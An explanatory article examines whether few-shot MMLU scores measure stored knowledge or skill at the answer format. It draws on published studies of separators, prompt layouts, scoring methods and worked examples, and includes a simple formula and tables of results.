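# Do few-shot MMLU scores measure stored knowledge or skill at following the answer format?

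## What is an MMLU score, and how could format get into it?

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test for language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT. It has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, and a model's score is the percentage of questions where it picks the correct one. Since its release in 2020, MMLU has become one of the most widely used tests for comparing models, and many readers treat the score as a single measure of how much a model knows. The strongest models of mid-2024 scored about 88%, and developers have since moved towards harder tests.

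A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. To test it on multiple-choice questions, someone has to write each question as a prompt and choose a rule for turning the model's output into A, B, C or D. These choices can change the score a lot, even with the same model and questions. On a sample of 1,000 questions, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured 75.2 to 77.2% for one model under three scoring methods, and 21.1% under a fourth that did not fit the prompt's layout. An MMLU score could therefore reflect what a model has learned about subjects such as law and virology, how well it handles lettered options, or both.

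### The questions

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because the existing tests were becoming too easy for models. The best models passed human performance on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and reached human level on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about the same time. Models had also been trained on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, and the existing tests covered little of that material.

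Graduate and undergraduate students collected the new questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, as well as questions written for undergraduate courses and for readers of Oxford University Press books. Some subjects appear at more than one level. High School Psychology has questions like those on the American Advanced Placement exams, while Professional Psychology draws on practice questions for the exam psychologists take to enter the profession.

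The subjects differ in size and in the kind of questions they contain. Each has at least 100 test questions, but *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) counts 3,153 in the 19 science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) subjects and 10,889 in the other 38. One Global Facts question is a single line about the share of the world's one-year-olds with a vaccination, while one Professional Law question is a long paragraph about a man who shoots through his neighbour's window because he is angry about a noisy party.

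The 2020 paper reports 15,908 questions, with five per subject used as worked examples, 1,540 for choosing settings, and 14,079 for the test itself. The released files contain 14,042 test questions, and later work uses that number, including *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models. A few questions appear more than once, and Stanford AIMS's *MMLU*, a catalogue entry for the test, reports 13,937 distinct questions.

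Random guessing scores 25% on average, and crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile score of real exam-takers where they had it and an educated guess elsewhere.

### What its authors wanted to measure

The stated aim of MMLU was to measure "knowledge acquired during pretraining". Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. A base model has had only this stage. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions and reply in conversation.

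Earlier tests usually came with a large training set of similar questions, but MMLU deliberately has none. Hendrycks and colleagues use law to explain why. Fewer than 5,000 questions from the American multistate bar exam were available, far too few to teach anyone the law, whereas a single legal encyclopedia runs to 164 volumes. A model that does well on the law questions should therefore have learned the law from other text.

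As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the form of the test is therefore "not identical to the format in which information is acquired during pretraining". They counted this as a benefit, because a model that trains on thousands of questions from one source can learn the quirks of that source and score well without learning the subject. The difference makes sense as a defence against that problem, but it also means that a model has to apply a fact in a different form from the one it learned. An anatomy textbook explains in prose which part of the embryo the hyoid bone comes from, while MMLU puts the same fact in one of four lettered lines with "Answer:" underneath.

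Hendrycks and colleagues meant the test to cover problem solving as well as recall, and their results show that a model can recall a rule and still fail to apply it. OpenAI's GPT-3, the main model in their paper, could spell out the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations but gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were STEM subjects heavy on mathematics or calculation.

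How much the total score reflects recall is still debatable. Paquin and Jain fitted a statistical model of question difficulty and model ability to the answers of 1,000 open models, and they conclude that the total mainly measures retrieval of facts rather than reasoning. Their simplest evidence is that more than three quarters of the questions are outside STEM, though they find the same tilt toward retrieval when the STEM and non-STEM parts are made equal in length. Their other evidence is weaker, because STEM and non-STEM ability were barely separable, with a correlation of 0.965, and nine measures of a question's complexity explained under 4% of the variation in difficulty across the whole test. STEM is also a crude stand-in for reasoning, as they admit, since college biology is largely recall and formal logic, which MMLU files under the humanities, is largely inference. When studying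 the effect of format, it does little harm to count an answer as known if the model can either recall it or work it out.

### From prompt to mark

The text that a model receives is its prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues open each prompt with a line naming the subject. Then come up to five worked examples, each with its options and the correct letter, then the test question, and the prompt ends on "Answer:". A worked example of this kind is a shot, so the usual arrangement is five-shot, and a prompt without examples is zero-shot. The same five examples serve for every question in a subject. Here is a one-shot prompt, assembled from two high school mathematics questions in the paper, with the second slightly reworded:

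```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about high school mathematics.

Compute i + i^2 + i^3 + ... + i^258 + i^259.
A. -1
B. 1
C. i
D. -i
Answer: A

The list 25, 26, ..., 100 contains how many numbers?
A. 75
B. 76
C. 22
D. 23
Answer:
```

The model assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or single character) that might come next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after this prompt it gives 0.30 to B, 0.20 to A, 0.06 to C and 0.04 to D, and spreads the other 0.40 over the rest of its vocabulary. The scoring code compares only the four letters. B has the highest probability of the four and is the right answer, so the question counts as correct. If A had received 0.31, the question would have counted as wrong. The MMLU score is the share of the roughly 14,000 questions that count as correct. In practice the code often compares log-likelihoods,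 the logarithms of these probabilities, which keeps the ranking the same and avoids very small numbers.

The 0.40 that the code ignores can matter. Hugging Face ran a well-known public ranking of open models, and its post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives a made-up case in which the correct letter is more probable than the other three, but the most probable token of all is the word "Zygote". The method above gives the model full credit, but if the model had to write out its answer, it would write "Zygote" and get none.

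Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-3 in four sizes, which they give in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. These were its few-shot scores, in percent:

| GPT-3 size | Humanities | Social science | STEM | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 24.4 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 26.1 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| 13 billion | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
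| 175 billion | 40.8 | 50.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

With this many questions, the standard error of a pure guesser's score is under 0.4 points, so the 13-billion-parameter model was at best slightly better than guessing. The largest model did much better than guessing, scoring 43.9% with worked examples and about 37.7% without. Its scores by subject ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry.

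The table fits two explanations. The natural one is that the three smaller models had not learned the material. But the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on much of the same text as the larger one, so it would be odd if it had learned nothing about US foreign policy. Perhaps it had learned some of the material but could not connect it to the right answer letter.

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly checked for format effects in an appendix. GPT-3 often got similar scores with different layouts. UnifiedQA was more sensitive and lost several points when they removed a marker that closes its input. UnifiedQA, which scored 48.9% with 11 billion parameters, had been trained further on other question-answering datasets. This was an early case of training on the test task, which means training on material that resembles a test's type of task without using the test's own questions.

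### Stored knowledge and format skill

Stored knowledge is information that a model learned during training and can use to answer a question, whatever form the question takes. Format skill is the ability to answer in the form that the test's prompt and scorer require.

Developmental psychologists have long needed a similar distinction, because a young child may fail a task for lack of the ability being studied or for an incidental reason, such as not understanding the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply it to language models, treating performance as a combination of underlying knowledge and the ability to interpret and perform the task. They posed the same kind of problem in more and less demanding ways, for example by having a model produce an answer or choose between given answers. Models did worse on the demanding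 versions of all four tasks (analogies, trick word problems, predicting words and judging grammar), and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. None of the four tasks was MMLU, so the size of the gap does not carry over. If the pattern does, format lowers weak models' scores the most, and weak models are at the bottom of the GPT-3 table.

This worry concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that about a fifth use structured answer formats that can be a challenge in themselves. They advise testing formatting ability separately, which MMLU does not do.

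What counts as format skill depends on how the tester reads the answer, and for MMLU there are three main ways:

- Letter scoring, the original method, shows all the options and takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability.
- Cloze scoring shows no options and takes the option text that the model finds most probable after the question.
- Generated-answer scoring lets the model write a reply, and an extraction rule, often a text pattern, decides which option the reply has chosen.

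In the earlier question about the list from 25 to 100, letter scoring requires the model to arrive at 76 and also link it to the letter beside it, a step called symbol binding. Cloze scoring removes the letters and compares the probabilities of "75", "76", "22" and "23" directly. This suits base models, which are trained to continue text, but *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that a phrase can be probable because it is common English and not because it answers the question. Longer options also tend to be less probable, so testers usually adjust for length, as *Models Know Models Best* (2026) describes. Gu and colleagues note that an option such as "none of the above" makes little sense when the model isn't shown the other options.

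When a test scores generated answers, the model has to write something that the extraction rule can parse. "The list has 76 numbers" may be the correct answer, but a rule that searches for an answer letter will find nothing in it. To prevent this, the zero-shot prompt in Inspect's *MMLU*, part of a testing toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute, instructs the model to reply with only the word "ANSWER", a colon and a letter. Testers use generated answers partly because many companies' interfaces supply no token probabilities, which is the reason Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives for its own switch to generated letters.

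Instruction-tuned models also use a chat template, fixed markup that software places around a message before the model reads it. The template can change where in the reply the answer letter is likely to appear. Verma's 21.1% arose because the scorer looked for the letter in the first position after the template, where it did not reliably appear.

Letter scoring removes only part of the format problem. It eliminates unreadable replies, since one of the four letters always scores highest, but the result still depends on the model linking each answer to its letter (symbol binding) and on the letter being due at the position the scorer checks. Some researchers hold that letter scoring avoids the problem entirely. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), for example, adopts five-shot letter scoring on the ground that it measures a model's internal knowledge rather than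 its compliance with a format.

### Why one score cannot separate the two

A small formula makes the difficulty concrete. It is an illustration and not a fitted model of any real system. Let k be the share of questions to which the model knows the answer, b the chance that a known answer comes out in a form the scorer can read, and g the chance of credit in all other cases. Then

accuracy = kb + (1 − kb)g

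The first term covers questions where the model knows the answer and gives it in the required format. On the rest, whether it doesn't know the answer or knows it but fails to give it in that format, the model scores at the guessing rate, which is 0.25 with four options.

If a model knows 60% of the answers and delivers 95% of those, its score is 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.25, or 67.8%. With a format it handles badly, it might deliver only half of the answers it knows (b = 0.5), and its score would drop to 47.5% even though it knows just as much. A model that knows only 30% of the answers but delivers all of them would also score 47.5%. Because k and b enter the formula only as a product, a single score can determine that product but not k or b separately.

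Rearranging the formula gives kb = (accuracy − g)/(1 − g), which is about 0.25 for the largest GPT-3. The model could have had the knowledge to answer a quarter of the questions and used it every time, or had the knowledge to answer half and used it half the time. Since b cannot exceed 1, the score sets a minimum for k but no maximum. For the three smaller models, kb is close to zero, which could be because k is low or because b is.

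A second score helps if it comes from the same model on the same questions in a different format. Knowledge is then constant, so under the formula any difference between the scores comes from delivery or a change in g. If g is constant, the difference equals k(1 − g) times the change in b. When b falls from 0.95 to 0.5, the model with k = 0.6 loses 20 points, while one with k = 0.3 would lose 10. The same format failure therefore lowers the score more for a model that knows more, which complicates any comparison of how sensitive two models are to format.

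The formula leaves out partial knowledge. A model that rules out one wrong option on every question and guesses among the rest scores 33.3% without knowing any of the answers. Ruling out two gives 50%, more than the largest GPT-3 scored. So the conclusion that GPT-3 knew at least a quarter of the answers holds only if it guessed blindly on the rest, which is unlikely for a model of that kind.

It also treats all delivery failures alike. Under letter scoring, a fumbled answer still has about a one-in-four chance of being marked correct, but a written reply that the extraction rule cannot read scores zero, so g is 0. If every failure were of this second kind, the model with k = 0.6 and b = 0.5 would score 30% instead of 47.5%. Newer models have trouble with format too. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6, an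 open model, on MMLU and several other benchmarks. They left MMLU out of the model's overall average, and blamed the prompt's format rather than a lack of knowledge.

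## How much does the wording of the prompt change the score?

Changing the layout of an MMLU prompt usually moves a model's score by a few points, but can move it by 20 or more, even when the questions, options and worked examples stay the same. Researchers report both the typical and the extreme shifts as "prompt sensitivity", so studies that seem to disagree are often measuring different things.

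### One character between the examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between worked examples. They tried 30 separators (a newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols) on four open instruction-tuned models and on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the MMLU scores in percent. The number before the B in a model's name is its parameter count in billions, and the last column leaves out each model's seven highest and seven lowest scores.

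| Model | Highest | Lowest | Mean | Middle 16 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 (newline) | 33.7 (ampersand) | 39.8 | 37.5 to 41.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 (exclamation mark) | 30.8 (question mark) | 43.4 | 38.7 to 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 (exclamation mark) | 40.1 (dollar sign) | 49.7 | 44.4 to 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 (exclamation mark) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 73.7 | 71.1 to 76.8 |
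| GPT-4o | 78.6 (at sign) | 33.0 (question mark) | 69.3 | 68.3 to 73.4 |

The summary in the paper puts Qwen's lowest score at 41.5%, but the full results include the 40.1% shown here.

Gemma's results show how misleading a single score can be. Under the previous section's formula, which assumes blind guessing, a score of 60.2% means that Gemma knew the answer and gave it on 47% of the questions. With the question mark, the figure is 8%, although the model knew just as much. The larger Llama's scores varied almost as much as the smaller one's, with a range of 16 points compared with 18.

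If every model has to use the same separator, Su and colleagues' full results support only a weaker version of their conclusion that a tester can put any model in the lead by changing it. Among the three small models, Qwen comes first with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other five, so Llama-3.1-8B never leads. To put Llama first, a tester would have to give it a good separator and its rivals bad ones. The margins still vary widely with the separator. Qwen beats Gemma by 14.8 points with an opening bracket and loses to it by 7.7 with a hash sign.

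Su and colleagues added a phrase to the prompt's opening line naming the character that separated the examples. Qwen's mean score over the 30 separators rose by 14.2 points, from 49.7% to 63.9%. The phrase contains no information about law or virology, so Qwen must have had some stored knowledge that it did not use with the original prompts. The two Llama models gained less than 3 points each, and their ranges stayed about as wide.

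### Wrong letters or unreadable replies?

Su and colleagues used letter scoring for the four open models, so every point these models lost was due to a wrong letter, not an unreadable reply. But a wrong letter does not necessarily mean that the model lacked the fact. The examples and the question were inside the user's message in the chat template, so the scorer probably compared letters at the very start of the reply. As in Verma's test, the model's answer letter may have been due later in the reply. An odd separator could make this mismatch more likely by obscuring the pattern in the examples. Su and colleagues did not test that explanation, but they found a related effect on a different task, in which Llama-3.1-8B had to look up an entry in a list. The model's attention scores for the right entry were 25% higher with newlines between the entries than with spaces.

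For GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface supplied no token probabilities, so Su and colleagues scored its generated answers instead. The standard text pattern for extracting the letter failed on GPT-4o's replies, so they wrote their own. Their pattern accepts a letter at the start of a reply if it is followed by a full stop, a space or the end of the text, but it would miss a reply that began "B: 76". They do not report how many replies it missed. If GPT-4o kept its median accuracy of 70.4% on the replies the pattern matched, a score of 33.0% would mean that the pattern missed about 53% of replies. This is only a calculation, but it shows that the question-mark result could arise without any change in which answers GPT-4o favoured.

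Unreadable replies can cause drops of that size. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, ran four instruction-tuned models on seven question-answering tests (not including MMLU) with five sets of formatting instructions. The gap between the best and worst instructions averaged 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 points for Microsoft's Phi-4. When the instructions asked for JSON, Phi-4 usually wrapped its reply in markup that the scorer did not accept. Only 2.8% of its replies were readable, and Phi-4 scored 0.7%. Across all combinations of model, test and instructions, accuracy and readability had a correlation of 0.825. Some of that correlation comes from the study's design, because Mehta marked every unreadable reply as wrong and cut replies off at 24 tokens, which leaves little room for a model that explains itself before answering.

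The separator results also call for caution because even the best scores were low. Su and colleagues say they designed their set-up for consistency and realistic use, not for the highest score. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured 87.2% for GPT-4o when it answered directly, nearly 9 points above its best result with any of the 30 separators. They also measured 66.6% for Llama-3-8B and 66.0% for Gemma-7B. Both are older base models, yet they scored higher than the best results for their successors in the table. Su and colleagues' settings also remove the usual space between "Answer:" and the letter, which can itself affect scores. The separators may therefore have had such large effects partly because the models were already handling the rest of the format poorly.

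Another result in the same paper supports this reading. Su and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on a public set of instructions and replies and repeated the test with all 30 separators. It scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU, higher than Llama-3.1-8B scored with any separator. They present the experiment as a failed attempt to improve robustness, because training with varied separators gave no better results than ordinary training. They don't give the model's scores before training, so it isn't clear that the training made it stable. Still, the range of about one point shows that odd punctuation doesn't always cause large swings in score.

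*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) offers a general account of why such small changes can matter. Each layer of a model turns the prompt into a new set of internal numbers. The effect of a rewording on the answer's log-likelihood depends roughly on how far apart the two versions of the prompt are in these numbers, multiplied by how strongly the output responds to a change in them. In the models tested, the response weakened in later layers but the distance between the versions grew, so the product did not shrink towards zero. The product sets an upper limit on the change in log-likelihood, and a high limit allows a large shift but doesn't prove that one occurs.

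### Ordinary changes of layout

Few testers would separate their examples with a question mark, but people do use the formats compared in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave four OpenAI models the same content as plain text, Markdown (which marks headings with hash signs), JSON and YAML (both formats for structured data). These are the MMLU scores of three of the models, averaged over the 57 subjects. The fourth, another version of GPT-3.5, scored almost the same as the version shown.

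| Layout | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4-1106-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 54.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| Markdown | 50.0 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| YAML | 56.4 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| JSON | 59.7 | 77.8 | 73.9 |

For both versions of GPT-4, scores differed by less than a point across plain text, Markdown and YAML prompts, and JSON accounted for most of the range. GPT-3.5's scores varied more, and JSON was its best layout. The gap between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-1106-preview was therefore 14 points with JSON prompts and 31 points with Markdown.

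It is unclear why GPT-4 scores lower with JSON. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-4-32k fell from 76.2% with plain text to 22.0% with JSON, which He and colleagues traced to replies that contained reasoning but no code. They do not report a similar check for MMLU.

They also measured how often a model gave identical responses under two layouts. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the figure was only 16% between Markdown and JSON. The comparison was probably between whole replies, which can differ in wording while choosing the same option. It can hardly have been between the chosen letters, because two models that picked letters independently, with accuracies of 50% and 60%, would agree on more than a third of the questions.

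The usual effect looks similar with more prompts and more models. Wang and colleagues tried 24 prompts that they considered reasonable. On MMLU, the gap between a model's best and worst score was generally 4 to 5 points, and the largest was 10.98. On MMLU-Pro, their harder successor to MMLU, the gap was about 2 points, with a maximum of 3.74. MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 questions, most with ten options. The paper does not list the 24 prompts, so readers can't judge how unusual the worst ones were.

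Wang and colleagues take the smaller gap between prompts on MMLU-Pro as a sign that it is the more robust test. Part of the difference may reflect lower scores, since a model that knows fewer answers has fewer to lose when the format causes errors. Llama-3-8B scored 38 points above chance on MMLU and 25 above it on MMLU-Pro when it reasoned before answering. That is a drop of a third, while the usual gap between prompts fell by more than half. GPT-4o scored about equally far above chance on both tests, so lower scores explain little of the difference for the strongest models.

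Before these MMLU studies, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied separators, spacing, capital letters and list numbering on 53 other language tasks in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They measured each model's spread on a task, meaning its best score minus its worst. The largest spread, which later papers often cite, was 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B on one task. With ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across their settings and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5. The format could also change which of two models scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, switching to another reversed their order by at least 2 points about 14% of the time.

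Researchers have found similar effects from changing the words themselves. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, describes a study of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another study it reviews, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points apart. The standard deviation across prompts was 15.6 points for that model and 13.3 for the 7-billion-parameter version. These figures come from other tasks, so their size does not carry over to MMLU, but they suggest that larger models are not always less sensitive to wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares five multiple-choice templates that differ only in capitals, colons and brackets. The pair with the highest average sensitivity differed in whether they used "Answer:"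 or "ANSWER::".

### The range and the typical spread

The gap between the best and worst score tends to grow as researchers try more prompts, because a new prompt can widen the gap but can't narrow it. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 2 standard deviations with 4 prompts, 3 with 10, 4 with 30 and 5 with 100. Wang and colleagues found a gap of 4 to 5 points over 24 prompts on MMLU, which therefore implies a standard deviation of a little over one point. A prompt picked at random from those 24 will usually give a score within a point or two of the model's average.

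A few extreme results can also make a range misleading. GPT-4o's 30 scores run from 33.0% to 78.6%, a range of 45.6 points. Without the two lowest scores, for the question mark (33.0%) and the colon (48.9%), the range shrinks to 17.6 points and the standard deviation falls from 8.8 points to about 4, close to the larger Llama's. Sixteen of the 30 scores lie within 5 points of each other.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.0% with a newline as the separator, 48.0% with an exclamation mark, and between 33.7% and 43.7% with the others. Of the 30 separators, the newline is the closest to the blank line in the usual MMLU prompt. The model's mean of 39.8% understates its score with a sensible separator, because hardly anyone would use most of the 30.

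How much the prompt changes the score also depends on the number of questions. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates each, generated automatically by swapping separators, spaces and similar features. Scores on the whole test varied relatively little across templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, however, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart.

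Chance alone would produce some of that difference. Suppose a change of template alters the mark on one question in ten, with gains and losses equally likely. In a subject with 100 questions, the score would typically shift by about 3 points. Over all 14,042 questions, the overall score would typically shift by less than 0.3 points, because the gains and losses nearly cancel.

The effects of prompt wording cancel out across subjects only if the same template does not help in every subject. Maia Polo and colleagues checked this by ranking the 100 templates by score in each subject, separately for each model. They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Agreement was below 0.3 for 13 of the 15 models and highest, at 0.45, for Gemma-7B-it. A template that suits a model in chemistry may therefore do nothing for it in law. As a result,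 the total score varies far less with the template than the subject scores do, and a claim such as "this model is better at virology" needs much more care about the prompt than a claim about MMLU as a whole.

The separator results do not fit this pattern of cancellation. Su and colleagues found that scores swung in topics from history to mathematics, and that totals moved by 16 points or more. A format that disrupts how a model processes the examples, or how a scorer parses the replies, can shift scores in every subject in the same direction, so adding more questions will not average out the effect.

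### Averaging over templates

Using the same prompt template for every model can still favour one model over another, as the JSON results show. Sclar et al. and Maia Polo et al. both found that the templates that suit one model have little in common with those that suit another, so a bad template does not lower all models' scores equally.

Averaging scores over several prompt templates reduces the effect of wording. If a model's score has a standard deviation of 4 points across templates, its mean over ten randomly chosen templates has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points (4/√10). For the difference between two such models whose scores vary independently across templates, the standard deviation falls from 5.7 points with one template to 1.8 with ten. A 3-point lead would therefore mean little with one template and somewhat more with ten.

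The obstacle is cost, since 100 templates would normally require 100 full runs of the test. Maia Polo and colleagues propose a cheaper method, PromptEval, which borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Picture a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question, where each cell records whether the model answered correctly. PromptEval fills in a small sample of cells, chosen so that every template and every question gets roughly equal coverage. It then fits a model to predict the rest. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

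P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ describes how well the template works and β how hard the question is. With θ = 1, a question with β = 0 has a 73% chance of a correct answer and one with β = 2 has 27%. With a worse template, θ = 0.5, these fall to 62% and 18%. Every observed cell helps to estimate both its template and its question, so a template can receive a usable estimate from a handful of questions. More elaborate versions also use features of the template, such as whether it contains dashes or colons.

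PromptEval then combines the observed and predicted cells into an estimated score for each template, and these 100 scores form the distribution. On MMLU, it estimated this distribution accurately with about as much computation as two ordinary runs. The median needed the fewest evaluations, and the extremes needed more. The simplest version assumes that a good template helps on every question, so it can't represent a template that helps on some questions and hurts on others.

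No statistical method can decide which templates belong in the pool. Llama-3.1-8B would have a lower average on a pool full of strange separators than on a pool of familiar layouts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, treats the format as part of how a test is administered and recommends that researchers publish the exact template, the number of variants they tried and the rule they used to combine the scores. It also notes that rerunning the same template shows only that the computation is repeatable. To learn whether the measurement is robust, a tester has to change something, such as the instructions, the examples or the order of the options.

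The best summary also depends on what the tester wants to know. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile for a user with no such experience. The upper end is the most informative about stored knowledge. A poor prompt can hide knowledge but can't create it, so a high score gives a stronger lower bound on what the model knows than an average that includes prompts it handles badly. But the highest of 100 scores is partly luck, especially in a subject with only 100 questions. To guard against this, a tester can use half the questions to choose the template and the other half to measure the score.

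## What do the worked examples in the prompt contribute?

The five worked examples in a standard MMLU prompt usually raise a base model's score by a few points and an instruction-tuned model's by less. Some models score lower with the examples. To find out what information models get from the examples, researchers have removed them, replaced them, changed their answers to wrong ones and reordered them.

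### What five examples could teach

MMLU has 285 worked examples for about 14,000 test questions, so the examples can supply very few of the facts needed for the test. A gain of 3 points, which is typical of the base models below, means about 420 more correct answers, or one and a half per example. An example might occasionally help that much, for instance if it uses a formula that comes up again. But the five examples for a subject such as Professional Law, which has 1,534 test questions, are unlikely to cover much of it.

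Examples could also help by showing the layout, especially that a single letter follows "Answer:", or by indicating the type and difficulty of the questions. The prompt's opening line already gives some of this information, even without examples.

These explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the examples:

| Source of the gain | Examples with wrong answers | Trivial examples | Examples from another subject |
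|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Subject and level | Gain mostly remains | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Facts or methods | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |

The predictions hold only if the new examples don't lower scores themselves, and they might. A model could answer less accurately if the prompt introduces anatomy questions but then gives examples about marketing.

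### Scores with and without examples

The largest GPT-3 model's score rose steadily as Hendrycks and colleagues added examples, from about 37.7% with none to 43.9% with five. Under the formula from the first section, the share of questions where GPT-3 both knew the answer and delivered it rose from 17% to 25%. Unless the examples gave away answers, the score without examples did not reflect about a third of the knowledge that GPT-3 could use with five.

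Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ran 11 open models on the full test with letter scoring. Four of the base models have an instruction-tuned counterpart in the study (scores in percent):

| Model | Base, no examples | Base, five examples | Tuned, no examples | Tuned, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.8 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52.1 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 53.5 |
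| Llama-2-70B | 65.4 | 68.8 | 61.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6 | 62.4 | 53.5 | 54.0 |

The other three models, all base models, gained between 2.1 and 3.0 points. On average, five examples added 2.9 points for the seven base models and 0.9 for the four tuned ones. The tuned models probably gained less because instruction tuning had already taught them to answer questions.

Newer models can score lower with worked examples than without them. Verma had Qwen3-14B, an instruction-tuned model from 2025, write out its answers to 1,000 MMLU questions. It scored 77.2% without examples and 75.2% with five, a loss of 20 questions. If 100 of the answers had switched at random between right and wrong, the score would typically have shifted by about 10 questions. The drop therefore suggests that the examples lowered the score, but one run on one model can't show that they generally do so for models of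 this kind.

### Trivial examples and examples from other subjects

Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced the usual examples. In one experiment they used three sets of very easy questions written by GPT-4, which could teach a model little besides the layout. In another, which had two versions, they took the examples from unrelated subjects. The table averages the results from their appendix and gives the change in points relative to a prompt with no examples.

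| Examples in the prompt | Seven base models | Four instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Questions from another subject | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| Questions from the same subject | +2.9 | +0.9 |

For base models, trivial examples had almost no effect on scores, and examples from other subjects produced only about a quarter of the usual gain. If the examples helped mainly by showing the layout, trivial ones should have worked almost as well as real ones. Alzahrani and colleagues say that base models given other-subject examples score halfway between their results with no examples and with five, but that fits only Llama-2-7B, which gained 2.3 of its usual 4.1 points.

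Llama-2-7B was also the only model that clearly benefited from trivial examples, gaining 1.8 points. It had the lowest score of the 11 models, so the layout may have been an obstacle for it. This would match Hu and Frank's finding that extra task demands hurt weaker models most.

When Alzahrani and colleagues deleted the subject's name from the prompt, no model's score moved by more than 0.6 points, with or without examples. Naming the subject therefore can't be what makes same-subject examples useful, since the question itself usually makes the subject obvious. The examples also show how hard the questions are, how long they tend to be and what their wrong options look like. Some of this is format too, so the experiment can't fully separate knowledge of the subject from familiarity with its style of question.

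It may also understate the value of the layout. Tuned models did worse with trivial examples than with none, which suggests that irrelevant examples lower scores. If they have a similar effect on base models, it could hide a small benefit from seeing the layout.

Examples may also reduce a model's bias towards particular answer letters. Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much each model's accuracy varied depending on whether the correct answer was A, B, C or D. With five examples, this variation shrank for six of the seven base models, and for Llama-2-13B it fell from 12.0 points to 4.4. But it grew slightly for Llama-2-7B, which gained the most from the examples, so a reduction in letter bias can't explain that model's gain.

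### Examples with wrong answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) give the best-known evidence that it hardly matters whether the examples' answers are correct. They tested six language models with two scoring methods on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct answers with random ones lowered scores by an average of only 1.7 points in multiple-choice tasks and 2.6 in classification tasks, where a model sorts texts into categories. In multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the gain from examples even when all their answers were wrong.

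Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the questions with random sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When models scored each answer given the question, as is usual, replacing the answers with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points compared with random answers of the right kind. Examples with only questions or only answers worked about as well as no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that examples mostly help a model apply an ability it already has, by showing what the inputs and answers look like. On that view, a score without examples can understate what a model learned in pretraining.

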